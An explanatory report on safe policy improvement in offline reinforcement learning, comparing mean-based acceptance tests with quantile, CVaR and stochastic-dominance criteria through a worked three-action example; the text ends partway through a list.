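# Accepting a new policy only if its return distribution is no worse than the old one's

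## Logged data, returns and the distribution being compared

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. The methods use records of decisions made by an existing system or group of people to produce a new policy, or way of making decisions. They accept the new policy only if a statistical test supports the claim that it is no worse than the old one. In most of the literature, "no worse" means "no lower on average". Stricter methods go beyond the average and compare a low quantile of the outcomes, the mean of the worst ones, or the whole distribution. This matters when several good outcomes do not make up for one very bad one, as is often the case in medicine.

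### Policies, episodes and returns

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action, given what the decision-maker can observe. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, that action has probability 1. An episode is one complete run of decisions. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) uses a diabetes simulator in which an episode is one day, each step is one minute in a simulated patient's body, and the policy adjusts two parameters of the formula that sets the insulin dose before a meal.

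After each action the environment produces a reward, a number that scores the immediate result. The return G of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Rewards of 10, 20 and 40 give a return of 70 without discounting (γ = 1) and 10 + 18 + 32.4 = 60.4 with γ = 0.9. Some papers, such as *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), also rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1. If returns range from 0 to 80, a return of 40 becomes 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of policies.

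The behaviour policy, written β, generated the records and is also the standard of comparison. The candidate, written π, is the new policy that a learning algorithm proposes.

Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older work, learns a candidate policy from a fixed log without collecting more data. "Off-policy" is a broader term for any method that learns from another policy's data, and many of these methods keep collecting data as they learn. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) chose the narrower term for this reason. People usually work offline because trial and error is too expensive or dangerous, and the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) lists robotics, teaching software, healthcare and driving as examples. The drawback is that the learner cannot test a guess by trying it. The log contains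 only the consequences of actions the behaviour policy took, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the extra difficulty of the offline case to the actions that policy did not take.

Sometimes the behaviour policy is unknown or a mixture of several policies, as the definition in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows. Many learning algorithms still work in these cases, but most of the guarantees in this report do not hold, for a reason explained below with the importance weight.

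### An example with three actions

The example used throughout has a single decision, so an episode is one action and its return is one reward. The behaviour policy picks actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

| | Return 0 | Return 40 | Return 60 | Return 80 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50 |
| Action B | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 72 |
| Action C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 56 |
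| Behaviour policy | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 55.6 |

The last row is a mixture of the first three. For example, a return of 40 comes from A with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and from C with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, for a total of 0.38. A return of 0 comes only from B, with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

The obvious candidate is "always B". It raises the mean return by almost 30%, from 55.6 to 72, but also raises the chance of a zero return from 2% to 10%. Given enough data, any test that compares only means should accept it.

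### The distribution function, the quantile and CVaR

The return distribution of a policy is the set of probabilities of its different returns. Its most convenient form is the cumulative distribution function,

F(x) = Pr(G ≤ x),

the probability of a return of at most x. For the behaviour policy F(0) = 0.02, F(40) = 0.02 + 0.38 = 0.40, F(60) = 0.78 and F(80) = 1. For "always B", F stays at 0.10 from 0 until just below 80 and then jumps to 1. A low F is good, since it means that few episodes do as badly as x. "Always B" is therefore worse than the behaviour policy at x = 0 (0.10 against 0.02) and better at x = 40 (0.10 against 0.40).

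The quantile at level α reads the same curve in the other direction. It is the smallest return at which F reaches α:

Q(α) = min{x : F(x) ≥ α}.

At α = 0.1, the behaviour policy's quantile is 40, because F(0) = 0.02 is below 0.1 and F(40) = 0.40 is above it. The quantile for "always B" is 0, because its F(0) is exactly 0.1. In finance, the quantile is called value at risk.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, their name for the same quantity, motivated it with a plain recipe: sort the outcomes from worst to best, take the first α share, and average them. Out of 100 episodes that matched the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly, the worst ten would be two zeros and eight forties, and their average is 320/10 = 32. As a formula, CVaR is the average of all the quantiles up to level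 α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(p) dp = (0.02 × 0 + 0.08 × 40)/0.1 = 32.

For "always B" the worst tenth of episodes consists entirely of zeros, so its 10% CVaR is 0. For "always C" it is 40.

A common shorter definition takes CVaR to be the average of all returns at or below the quantile. The two definitions agree when returns vary continuously, but the shorter one gives the wrong value in this example. 40% of the behaviour policy's episodes return 40 or less, so it averages the worst 40% instead of the worst 10% and gives 15.2/0.4 = 38. Acerbi and Tasche correct it by subtracting the extra 30% of episodes at a return of 40, which gives (15.2 − 40 × (0.40 − 0.10))/0.1 = 32.

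The main text of *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* has a formula of the continuous kind too, which divides by α whatever the size of the tail; on the example it would give 15.2/0.1 = 152, well above the largest possible return. Chandak and colleagues deal with discrete returns in an appendix, where CVaR is the quantile minus the average shortfall below it, divided by α:

CVaR(α) = Q(α) − (1/α) E[max(0, Q(α) − G)] = 40 − (0.02 × 40)/0.1 = 32.

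(The appendix prints the general definition behind this as a minimum over all thresholds g. It has to be a maximum, since the expression falls without limit as g grows.)

Sign conventions can also cause confusion. Work that comes from finance often measures losses, so the bad tail is the upper one and a lower CVaR is better. Even specialists mix up the conventions. Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, corrected an equation in one of his own papers, which had defined value at risk from the upper tail and then used it as if it were defined from the lower. Below, higher returns are better, so the worst episodes are those with the lowest returns and a higher CVaR is better, except where the text refers to costs.

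Experiments can produce gaps between mean and CVaR about as large as the one in the example. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) trained a simulated car on a task where driving fast through one region risked a large penalty. An algorithm that maximised mean return learned to accelerate as hard as it could and reached the goal in 24 steps, with a mean return of 79.8 and a 10% CVaR of 15.6. Their risk-averse algorithm held its speed down before the risky region, took 33 steps, and scored 48.0 on both measures. Which policy is better depends on how much the worst tenth of drives should count.

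### Importance weights

All the numbers for "always B" so far came from the table, which nobody has in practice. What exists is a log of episodes under β, and the candidate would have produced a different mix of episodes. The importance weight corrects for the difference. For one logged episode with actions a₀, a₁, … in situations s₀, s₁, …, it is

w = [π(a₀|s₀)/β(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁)/β(a₁|s₁)] × …

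The weight w is the probability of the whole episode under the candidate policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Each of these is found by multiplying the policy's probabilities of taking each action by the environment's probabilities of each response. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and computing w requires no model of the patient or the road.

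For "always B", a logged B episode has weight 1/0.2 = 5, and an A or C episode has weight 0. Episodes with a return of 0 make up 2% of the log, and all of them chose B, so weighting them gives 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, the 10% that "always B" would produce. If each episode had two decisions in a row with the same probabilities, an episode that chose B twice would have weight 25.

The formula divides by β, so the log has to record the probability that the behaviour policy gave each action it took. Automated systems can store that number, but doctors and loan officers do not. Chandak and colleagues note that analysts can estimate the missing probabilities from the data, but that doing so loses the strict guarantee in the settings the paper considers. The candidate must also take only actions that the behaviour policy takes with at least some minimum probability. If there were a fourth action that β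 never took, the log would hold no episodes with that action to reweight.

### Two kinds of randomness

Returns vary from episode to episode even when the policy stays fixed. "Always B" returns 0 in one episode out of ten, and collecting more data will not change that. The standard name for this variation is aleatoric uncertainty. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) contrasts it with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having limited data and shrinks as data accumulate.

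In safe policy improvement, the second kind comes from the log, which is itself a random draw. If the same behaviour policy had run for the same number of episodes on other days, it would have produced a different log, and the learning algorithm might have proposed a different policy.

In the example, each episode has a 2% chance of returning 0, so the chance that a log of 50 episodes contains no zeros is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. In such a log, B appears to return 80 every time, and an algorithm that uses only the log will treat B as having no bad tail. The chance of seeing no zeros falls below 5% only when the log reaches 149 episodes. A log can also make B look worse than it is. If ten episodes chose B and four of those returned 0, which happens in about one in ninety logs with ten B episodes, B's average would be 48 and the algorithm would probably not choose it.

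Two of the four risk measures in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) correspond to the two kinds of randomness here. One is the CVaR across repeated episodes of one trained policy, and the other is the CVaR across repeated training runs of the same algorithm, though those runs differ through things like random seeds rather than the draw of a log. Low risk on one measure doesn't imply low risk on the other. For example, an algorithm can consistently return a policy that fails one episode in ten.

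Some training methods deliberately treat randomness in the environment and ignorance about the environment together. The algorithm in *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) trains a policy to avoid bad outcomes from either source. This is reasonable for training, but a guarantee must keep the two separate because it has a different number for each. The level α is the share of episodes, counted from the worst, that the criterion covers. The failure probability δ is the share of logs on which the whole procedure may go wrong.

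*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) has the statement in its general form. Let D be the random log, alg(D) the policy that the algorithm returns, and g a function that is at most 0 when a policy is acceptable. The requirement is

Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability runs over the draws of D. That paper uses average harmfulness for g, and nothing in the form depends on the choice. For a CVaR criterion, g is the behaviour policy's CVaR minus the returned policy's. In the example "always B" has g = 32 − 0 = 32 and fails, while "always C" has g = 32 − 40 = −8 and passes. Keeping the behaviour policy gives g = 0, so a procedure that declines to change anything never breaks the criterion. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the requirement becomes: for at least 95% of the logs that could have arisen, the worst tenth of episodes under the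 returned policy averages at least 32.

A weaker kind of guarantee holds only on average over logs. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such bounds are tighter than high-probability bounds but allow occasional violations. Suppose a procedure output "always C" for 90% of logs and "always B" for the other 10%. Its average CVaR over logs would be 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 = 36, which is above 32, so it would meet a guarantee about the average. It would fail the 95% guarantee, because for 10% of logs it would output a policy whose worst tenth of episodes all have zero return.

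The high-probability guarantee applies to the procedure, not to any particular policy it accepts. Thomas and colleagues note that calling a particular policy safe expresses a belief about it based on the data. Whether "always B" meets the criterion is a fact about the environment and doesn't depend on which data were logged.

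## How safe policy improvement works when only the average counts

In most safe policy improvement methods, g in the general requirement is the behaviour policy's mean return minus the new policy's. Some methods enforce the requirement by learning a candidate policy on part of the log and testing it on the rest. Others skip the test and limit how far the new policy may depart from the behaviour policy where the log contains little data.

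### One candidate, one test

High Confidence Policy Improvement, the algorithm of Thomas and colleagues, first learns a policy and then tests it. The user sets the failure probability δ and a floor ρ₋ for the mean return. In the experiments, δ was 0.05 and ρ₋ was an estimate of the initial policy's mean return, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is. In the three-action example, the behaviour policy's true mean is 55.6. If ρ₋ were 54, the algorithm could return a policy with a mean of 54.5 without violating the guarantee.

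The procedure has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. Search the training set for a single candidate. Among policies that look likely to pass the test, choose the one with the highest estimated mean return. If none looks likely to pass, choose the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. Use the test set to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's mean return, one that exceeds the true mean with probability at most δ.
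4. Return the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the behaviour policy stays in place.

The log is split to avoid the multiple comparisons problem. If the search tested two bad policies on the whole log, each could wrongly pass with probability up to δ, so the chance that at least one passes could reach 2δ. With twenty bad policies and independent tests at δ = 0.05, the chance would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and a real search considers far more than twenty policies. With the split, the test set is used only once, to test one policy. The guarantee then holds however poor the search is, and a careless search only makes the policy more likely to fail the test.

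Failed tests are common when data are scarce, because the search finds a policy that looks excellent on a few training episodes but turns out to be ordinary. Thomas and colleagues make these failures less common by searching only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy gives an action probability 0.4 and the mixing weight is 0.5, the mixture can give that action any probability between 0.2 and 0.7. They choose the weight by cross-validation within the training set.

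### Three lower bounds and their error rates

All three bounds use each test episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, times its importance weight. For "always B", a logged B episode with a return of 80 contributes 5 × 1 = 5, and every other episode contributes 0. Episodes that contribute 5 make up 18% of the log, so the average is 0.9, or 72/80. On the same scale, the floor is 55.6/80 = 0.695.

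The most cautious bound is a concentration inequality. It caps each contribution X at a value c and subtracts a margin:

average of min(X, c) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1)) − √(2 ln(2/δ) s²/m),

where m is the number of test episodes and s² the sample variance of the capped contributions. Without the cap, the margin would grow with the largest possible weight. Capping can only lower the average, since no contribution is negative, so the bound stays valid. One twentieth of the test data goes into choosing c. This bound assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and it is wide as a result.

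Student's t-test treats the average contribution as normally distributed, which is roughly true when m is large. The bound is the average minus t × s/√m, with t about 1.65 for δ = 0.05. The bootstrap draws 2,000 artificial samples from the contributions, with replacement, and takes the bound from the low end of their averages after correcting for bias and skew. Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm safe when it uses the concentration inequality but only "semi-safe" when it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, because those two methods rest on assumptions that are reasonable but strictly false.

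Even in the three-action example, the t-test needs much less data than the concentration inequality. Suppose the frequencies in the log match the true probabilities exactly. The t-test bound for "always B" then reaches 0.695 with about 240 test episodes, which takes a log of 300 episodes. The concentration inequality needs about 1,000 test episodes to reach the same value, which takes a log of roughly 1,300.

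Thomas and colleagues measured the error rates by computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a gamma distribution, which is skewed with a long upper tail. They ran 100,000 trials with samples of 20 to 2,000. A valid 95% bound exceeds the true mean in at most 5% of trials. The concentration inequality's bound never exceeded it. The t-test's error rate started below 5% and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap's stayed around 5% at every sample size. An error rate of zero when the user allows 5% means that the bound is lower than necessary, so the procedure rejects good candidates.

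These rates may not hold for long episodes. The gamma distribution in the trials has a skewness of 1.4, close to the 1.7 of the contributions in the example, where an episode has only one decision. Weights multiply across decisions, so with ten decisions, an episode in which every choice was B would have a weight of 5¹⁰, almost ten million, and would occur about once in ten million episodes. Most logs would contain no such episode, and the estimated mean of "always B" would be far too low to pass.

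### What the procedure achieved

Thomas and colleagues tried the single-pass procedure on Mountain Car, a standard control task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. With 50 episodes, the concentration inequality never led to a change of policy. With 900 it produced an improvement, and the cross-validated mixtures reduced the number of episodes needed to 400. The t-test needed less data, and the bootstrap needed the least. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

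Daedalus, an incremental version of the method, runs the best policy accepted so far, adds the new episodes to the log and tests again. With 200 Mountain Car episodes, it reached a rescaled return between 0.7 and 0.86 with the t-test and the bootstrap, compared with about 0.6 for the single pass, because better policies produce episodes that are more informative about still better ones. The version used in the experiments reuses old test episodes in later tests, so a new candidate is no longer fully independent of the data used to test it, and the guarantee strictly covers only the first change of policy. Even without this reuse, the guarantee holds for each round separately, so the chance of error can add up across rounds.

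The other two tasks were a 4 × 4 grid, with a reward of −1 per step and at most ten steps, and a digital marketing problem. The marketing policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page, and the data came from a Fortune 20 company. The bootstrap did best across the tasks and could certify an improvement from as few as 50 episodes. Daedalus wrongly accepted very few policies:

| Task | Runs | Wrongly accepted policies (5% allowed) |
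|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | below 0.6% |
| Digital marketing | 10 | 0 |

The marketing figure is the weakest evidence of the three. A procedure that went wrong in 5% of runs would have a 60% chance of completing ten runs without an error.

Philip Thomas and other co-authors later generalised the scheme into the Seldonian framework, named after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user writes one or more functions g that define unacceptable behaviour and gives each its own δ. The algorithm must satisfy the general requirement for each function, and it may return "No Solution Found". The 2025 work on reinforcement learning from human feedback with high-confidence safety constraints has the same two stages, a search and a held-out test.

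### Copying the behaviour policy where data are thin

Importance weighting treats each episode as one unit and ignores that different episodes pass through the same states. When the environment has a limited number of states, the analyst can instead use the log to estimate a model. For every state-action pair (one action in one state), the analyst counts how often each next state followed and uses the frequencies as probabilities. The simplest method, called Basic RL in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019), then computes the best policy for this model. It goes wrong when a pair appears only once or twice in the log and the outcome happened to be good.

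One remedy is to demand enough data everywhere. From a theorem by Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, it follows that the best policy in the model is at most a tolerance ζ worse than the behaviour policy, with probability at least 1 − δ, if every pair occurs at least this often:

N = 8V²/(ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ),

where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and V is the largest possible return. The requirement is enormous. For a 25-state grid with four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 0.1, it comes to about 8.2 million occurrences of each of the 100 pairs.

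Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping, or SPIBB, drops the demand that every pair meet the count. The user sets a threshold N∧. For pairs that occur fewer than N∧ times, the new policy copies the behaviour policy's probability, and it moves the remaining probability in that state to the best of the well-sampled actions. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with four actions, two of them rare:

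| Action | Estimated value | Behaviour policy | Enough data? | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Action 4 looks best but keeps its old probability because its estimate is based on too little data. The relaxed variant can lower the probability of a rare action but not raise it. This variant has no proof of safe improvement, though it did better in most of the experiments.

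In the three-action example, a log of 50 episodes contains B and C about ten times each. With a threshold of 20, both count as rare, so A is the only action left to optimise over and the policy does not change. With 500 episodes, B and C appear about 100 times each, and SPIBB switches to "always B".

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy's mean return is at most ζ below the behaviour policy's, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

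ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) √((2/N∧) ln(2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ)) − (estimated gain in the model).

The estimated gain is the new policy's mean return in the model minus the behaviour policy's. On the 25-state grid, the formula's first term is about 128 for a threshold of 20 and 57 for a threshold of 100, while returns lie between 0 and 1. The tolerance shrinks as the threshold rises, as it should, but at the thresholds used in the experiments it is larger than any possible loss, so the formula guarantees nothing. The case for SPIBB's safety therefore rests on the experimental results.

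The main SPIBB experiment used a 5 × 5 grid with four moves. A move went in the chosen direction 75% of the time, in the opposite direction 5%, and to each side 10%. The only reward was 1 at the far corner, discounted by the number of steps taken, so the optimal mean return of 0.6 corresponds to roughly ten steps and the behaviour policy's 0.4 to roughly eighteen. Basic RL improved on the behaviour policy on average, but unevenly, and more data did not always help. Some state-action pairs remained rare even in large logs, and the learned policies favoured those that had turned out well by luck. A rival method that subtracts a penalty from the reward for rare actions matched SPIBB's relaxed variant on average, but only within a narrow range of penalties, and it produced some catastrophic policies from small logs. The relaxed variant stayed above the behaviour policy even in the worst 1% of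 runs. The strict variant fell slightly below the behaviour policy in those runs only with logs of 10 episodes and a low threshold.

In Laroche and colleagues' comparison, High Confidence Policy Improvement was nearly safe but conservative, though they did not run it as designed. They set δ to 0.9, a confidence of 10%, because that value gave the best compromise in their search. Their version also scored eleven mixtures on the test data and returned the one with the highest lower bound, which reintroduces the multiple comparisons problem.

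### A CVaR over training runs

The paper reports "the worst 1% of runs" as "1%-CVaR". Laroche and colleagues drew 100,000 logs, trained a policy on each, and computed each policy's mean return. The 1%-CVaR is the average of the 1,000 lowest means. It measures how badly the algorithm can do when the log is unlucky, with each policy's good and bad episodes averaged into a single number.

An algorithm that returned "always B" for all 100,000 logs would therefore have a 1%-CVaR of 72, above the behaviour policy's 55.6. A reader who mistook that figure for a measure of the return distribution's tail would conclude that "always B" is safer than the policy it replaces.

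CVaR across training runs is still informative about how badly training can go. In *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) trained a standard neural-network learner, DQN, on 10,000 logged steps of a simulated helicopter task, over 300 runs. Its mean return was 0.22, but its 10%-CVaR, the average over the worst 30 runs, was −1, the lowest return an episode can have. Those 30 policies must therefore have failed on practically every flight. SPIBB's neural-network version beat the behaviour policy on both measures, although with neural networks the counts are only approximate and the proof no longer applies.

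### Limits that tighten gradually

SPIBB's threshold is all or nothing. Nadjahi and colleagues replace it with an error budget ε in each state:

Σₐ e(x, a) |π(a|x) − β(a|x)| ≤ ε,

where e(x, a) is an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the count. In the example, with a log of 500 episodes and δ = 0.05, e is about 0.18 for A and 0.31 for B. Moving a share p of the probability from A to B costs 0.49p, so a budget of 0.1 allows a move of about 0.2. The new policy picks A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and its mean is about 60. Because an error bound accompanies every change, the guaranteed loss in this one-decision case is at most ε × 80 = 8 points.

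On randomly generated environments, this method, Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB both on average and in the worst runs. Its theoretical support is weaker, because the simpler of its two bounds covers only one round of policy improvement and the other needs an assumption about the environment's unknown transition probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (2022) reports that the algorithms are "in fact not provably safe" and presents adapted versions.

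Both methods need the behaviour policy's action probabilities, as importance weighting does. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the analyst has to estimate them from the log.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, build the caution into the learned values. A Q-function gives, for each state and action, the expected return that follows. Their training objective pushes the estimates down for actions that the new policy favours and up for actions in the log. They prove that the resulting policy maximises

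J(π, M̂) − (λ/(1 − γ)) × average over states of D, with D = Σₐ π(a|s) (π(a|s)/β̂(a|s) − 1).

J is the mean discounted return, M̂ the model estimated from the log, β̂ the action frequencies in the log, and λ the strength of the penalty. D is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4 for "always B" and 0 for the behaviour policy. If the log matches the true probabilities, the best policy in the example with λ = 10 picks A 43%, B 36% and C 20% of the time. With λ at 1.6 or below, the best policy is "always B".

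The guarantee of Kumar and colleagues is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π, M) ≥ J(β̂, M) − ζ,

where M is the true environment. ζ is a sampling-error term minus the gain in the estimated model. The error term grows with √(D + 1) and with the square of 1/(1 − γ), and shrinks with the square root of the number of visits to each state. D + 1 is also the mean square of the importance weight in that state, 5 for "always B", so departing from the log inflates the uncertainty here much as it does in an importance-weighted test.

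This guarantee is weaker than the name "safe policy improvement" suggests. It compares the new policy with β̂, the observed frequencies, and the user does not choose ζ, which depends on the data and on constants that vary with the environment. ζ can be positive, in which case the new policy may be worse than the old one. The method also has no acceptance test, so it always returns a policy. The benchmark tables report average returns over four training runs, and four runs are too few to show how often a learned policy performs worse than the one that produced the data.

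### Adding a rule about unsafe states

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), who also work on safe policy improvement, object to mean-based safety in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that SPIBB only compares the new policy with a behaviour policy that it assumes to be safe, and doesn't limit how dangerous either policy can be. To address this, they add a shield that removes actions before the learning algorithm can choose them.

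The user lists the unsafe states, the target states and which transitions are possible. The method uses the log to build an interval for every transition probability, wide enough that all the intervals contain the true values with a stated probability. It then computes, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state, and blocks actions for which this probability is below a threshold. SPIBB then runs on the remaining actions.

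The intervals are wide when there is little data. In a problem with 400 possible transitions and an overall failure probability of 0.05, a state-action pair with 100 samples has a margin of 0.22 on each side, so an estimated 5% risk could be as high as 27%. With 10,000 samples, the margin is 0.022.

Galesloot and colleagues report that on four benchmarks the shielded version mostly prevented unsafe policies and improved both average and worst-case performance, especially with little data. However, the shield checks each state separately, without counting risk already taken. With a threshold of 90%, a policy could take a 10% risk three times in a row, as long as a safe continuation existed each time, and enter an unsafe state in about 27% of episodes.

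In the three-action example, a user who listed the zero return as unsafe and set the threshold at 95% would block B. The best remaining policy is "always C", whose mean return of 56 is only 0.4 above the behaviour policy's. The shield works here because the user knew in advance which outcome to forbid. It does not prevent a tail of poor returns that involves no listed state.

### What a guarantee on the mean permits

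Without a shield, more data makes "always B" more likely to be selected. If High Confidence Policy Improvement proposes it and tests it on 1,000 episodes with the t-test, it passes for about 97% of logs. None of these acceptances counts as an error, because the policy's mean of 72 is above 55.6. SPIBB reaches the same policy once B and C pass the count threshold, and Conservative Q-Learning reaches it once the penalty is small. Under "always B", 100 of every 1,000 episodes return 0, compared with 20 under the old policy.

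A test of means would accept even worse policies. Suppose a fourth action, D, returns 80 in 70% of episodes and 0 in the other 30%. Its mean is 56, the same as that of C, which never returns 0. Both means exceed the required minimum of 55.6, and no amount of data would lead the test to prefer C.

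## Choosing which part of the distribution must not get worse

To get a test that separates action C from action D, the user has to change the criterion g, that is, decide which feature of the behaviour policy's return distribution the candidate must match or beat. Most of the literature uses one of five criteria:

| Criterion | What the candidate must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Mean | its average return is at least β's |
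| One quantile | Q_π(α) ≥ Q_β(α) at one chosen level α |
| CVaR at one level | CVaR_π(α) ≥ CVaR_β(α) at one chosen level α |
| Second-order dominance | CVaR_π(α) ≥ CVaR_β(α) at every level α |
| First-order dominance | F_π(x) ≤ F_β(x) at every return x |

All five fit the general form of the guarantee. With first-order dominance, for example, g is the largest value of F_π(x) − F_β(x) over all x. It is 0 when dominance holds and positive when the candidate's curve is above the old one at any x.

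### What first-order dominance implies

The candidate policy first-order dominates the behaviour policy exactly when none of its quantiles is lower. If F_π is at or below F_β everywhere, then wherever F_π has reached a level p, F_β has reached it too, so the candidate's p-quantile is at least as high. Conversely, if F_π is above F_β at some return x, then at level p = F_π(x) the candidate's quantile is at most x and the behaviour policy's is above x, so the candidate is worse at that level.

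Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, mention an equivalent form of this condition. If we draw a level p uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and give each policy its own p-quantile as its return, both policies produce their usual return distributions over many draws. The candidate does at least as well as the old policy in every draw.

Everyone who prefers more return to less will therefore accept the candidate. A person's utility function u assigns a value to each return, and the person prefers the policy with the higher expected value of u(G). If u never decreases as the return rises, the candidate's utility is at least as high in every draw, and so is its average. With u(g) = g, this means the candidate's mean return is no lower. Conversely, let u be 1 for returns above x and 0 otherwise, so that its expected value is 1 − F(x). If the candidate is no worse for every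 such step function, then F_π(x) ≤ F_β(x) at every x. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the equivalence to a 1969 paper by Hadar and Russell.

Wu and colleagues also connect dominance to distortion risk measures, which are weighted averages of the quantiles with non-negative weights that sum to 1. The mean weights all quantiles equally, and CVaR puts all the weight on the lowest ones. First-order dominance holds exactly when the new policy is at least as good on every one of these measures.

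### What second-order dominance implies

The easiest way to check second-order dominance is through the average shortfall below a threshold x,

S(x) = E[max(0, x − G)],

in which an episode that returns more than x counts as zero. Dai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints*, define second-order dominance as S_π(x) ≤ S_β(x) at every x. This matches the definition by CVaR because each quantity determines the other:

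α CVaR(α) = max over x of [αx − S(x)], and S(x) = max over α of [αx − α CVaR(α)].

Lowering S everywhere can only raise the first maximum, and raising CVaR everywhere can only lower the second. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński used this duality in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean–Risk Models* to show that several risk measures built from quantiles and tails are consistent with second-order dominance.

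Second-order dominance can also be stated in terms of utility, as the condition that everyone who dislikes risk accepts the candidate. Their utility functions are concave, meaning that each extra point of return is worth no more than the one before. For a return g and a threshold x, the function −max(0, x − g) is non-decreasing and concave in g, so if all risk-averse people accept the candidate, its shortfall is no higher at any threshold. For the converse, *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (Haskell and Jain, 2018) approximates any concave utility function by its tangent lines and shows that the approximation is a positively weighted sum of such shortfall functions. If the candidate is no worse on each of them, it is no worse on the sum. The same argument applies to costs, with convex functions instead of concave ones.

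First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, because CVaR is an average of quantiles. Second-order dominance implies that the mean is no lower, because CVaR at level 1 is the mean.

"Always C" shows that the two kinds of dominance differ. Between two neighbouring returns of the behaviour policy, S_β is a straight line and S_π can only bend upwards, so the check needs only the thresholds 40, 60 and 80:

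| Threshold x | S for "always C" | S for the behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 60 | 8 | 8.8 |
| 80 | 24 | 24.4 |

"Always C" has the lower shortfall in every case, so it has second-order dominance over the behaviour policy. It doesn't have first-order dominance, because F(60) is 0.80 for "Always C" and 0.78 for the behaviour policy. Someone who cared only about reaching 80 would prefer the behaviour policy, which reaches it in 22% of episodes instead of 20%.

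Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), in *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, give a more intuitive description. One policy dominates another in the second order exactly when the worse one has the same return distribution as the better one plus a side bet whose average over the worst outcomes is zero or negative, wherever the line between worst and best is drawn. In the example, start from "always C" and add a side bet that loses 40 in one out of twenty of the episodes that return 40, and wins 20 in one out of twenty of those that return 60. This gives exactly the behaviour policy's distribution. The bet loses 2 points on average over the episodes at 40, 0.5 over those at 60 or less, and 0.4 over all episodes. No risk-averse person would want this bet, because it loses when things are already going badly and wins when they are going well.

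### The best mean each criterion allows

A policy can do at least as well as the behaviour policy on a quantile, or on a CVaR below level 1, and still have a lower mean. "Always A" has the same 10% quantile as the behaviour policy (40) and a higher 10% CVaR (40 against 32), but its mean is 50, which is 5.6 lower. In general, reducing all of a policy's returns above the α-quantile to the quantile itself lowers the mean without changing the quantile or the CVaR at that level. Users who choose one of these criteria therefore need to add a condition on the mean or, as below, look for the highest mean among the policies that pass.

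In the three-action example, that search is short because C is at least as good as A at every return. Replacing A with C doesn't hurt under any of the criteria, so the best candidate mixes only B and C. If it picks B with probability b, its mean is 56 + 16b and it returns 0 with probability 0.1b.

- The 10% quantile stays at 40 as long as fewer than 10% of episodes return 0, so any b below 1 passes.
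- The 10% CVaR is 40(1 − b), which must be at least 32, so b can be at most 0.2.
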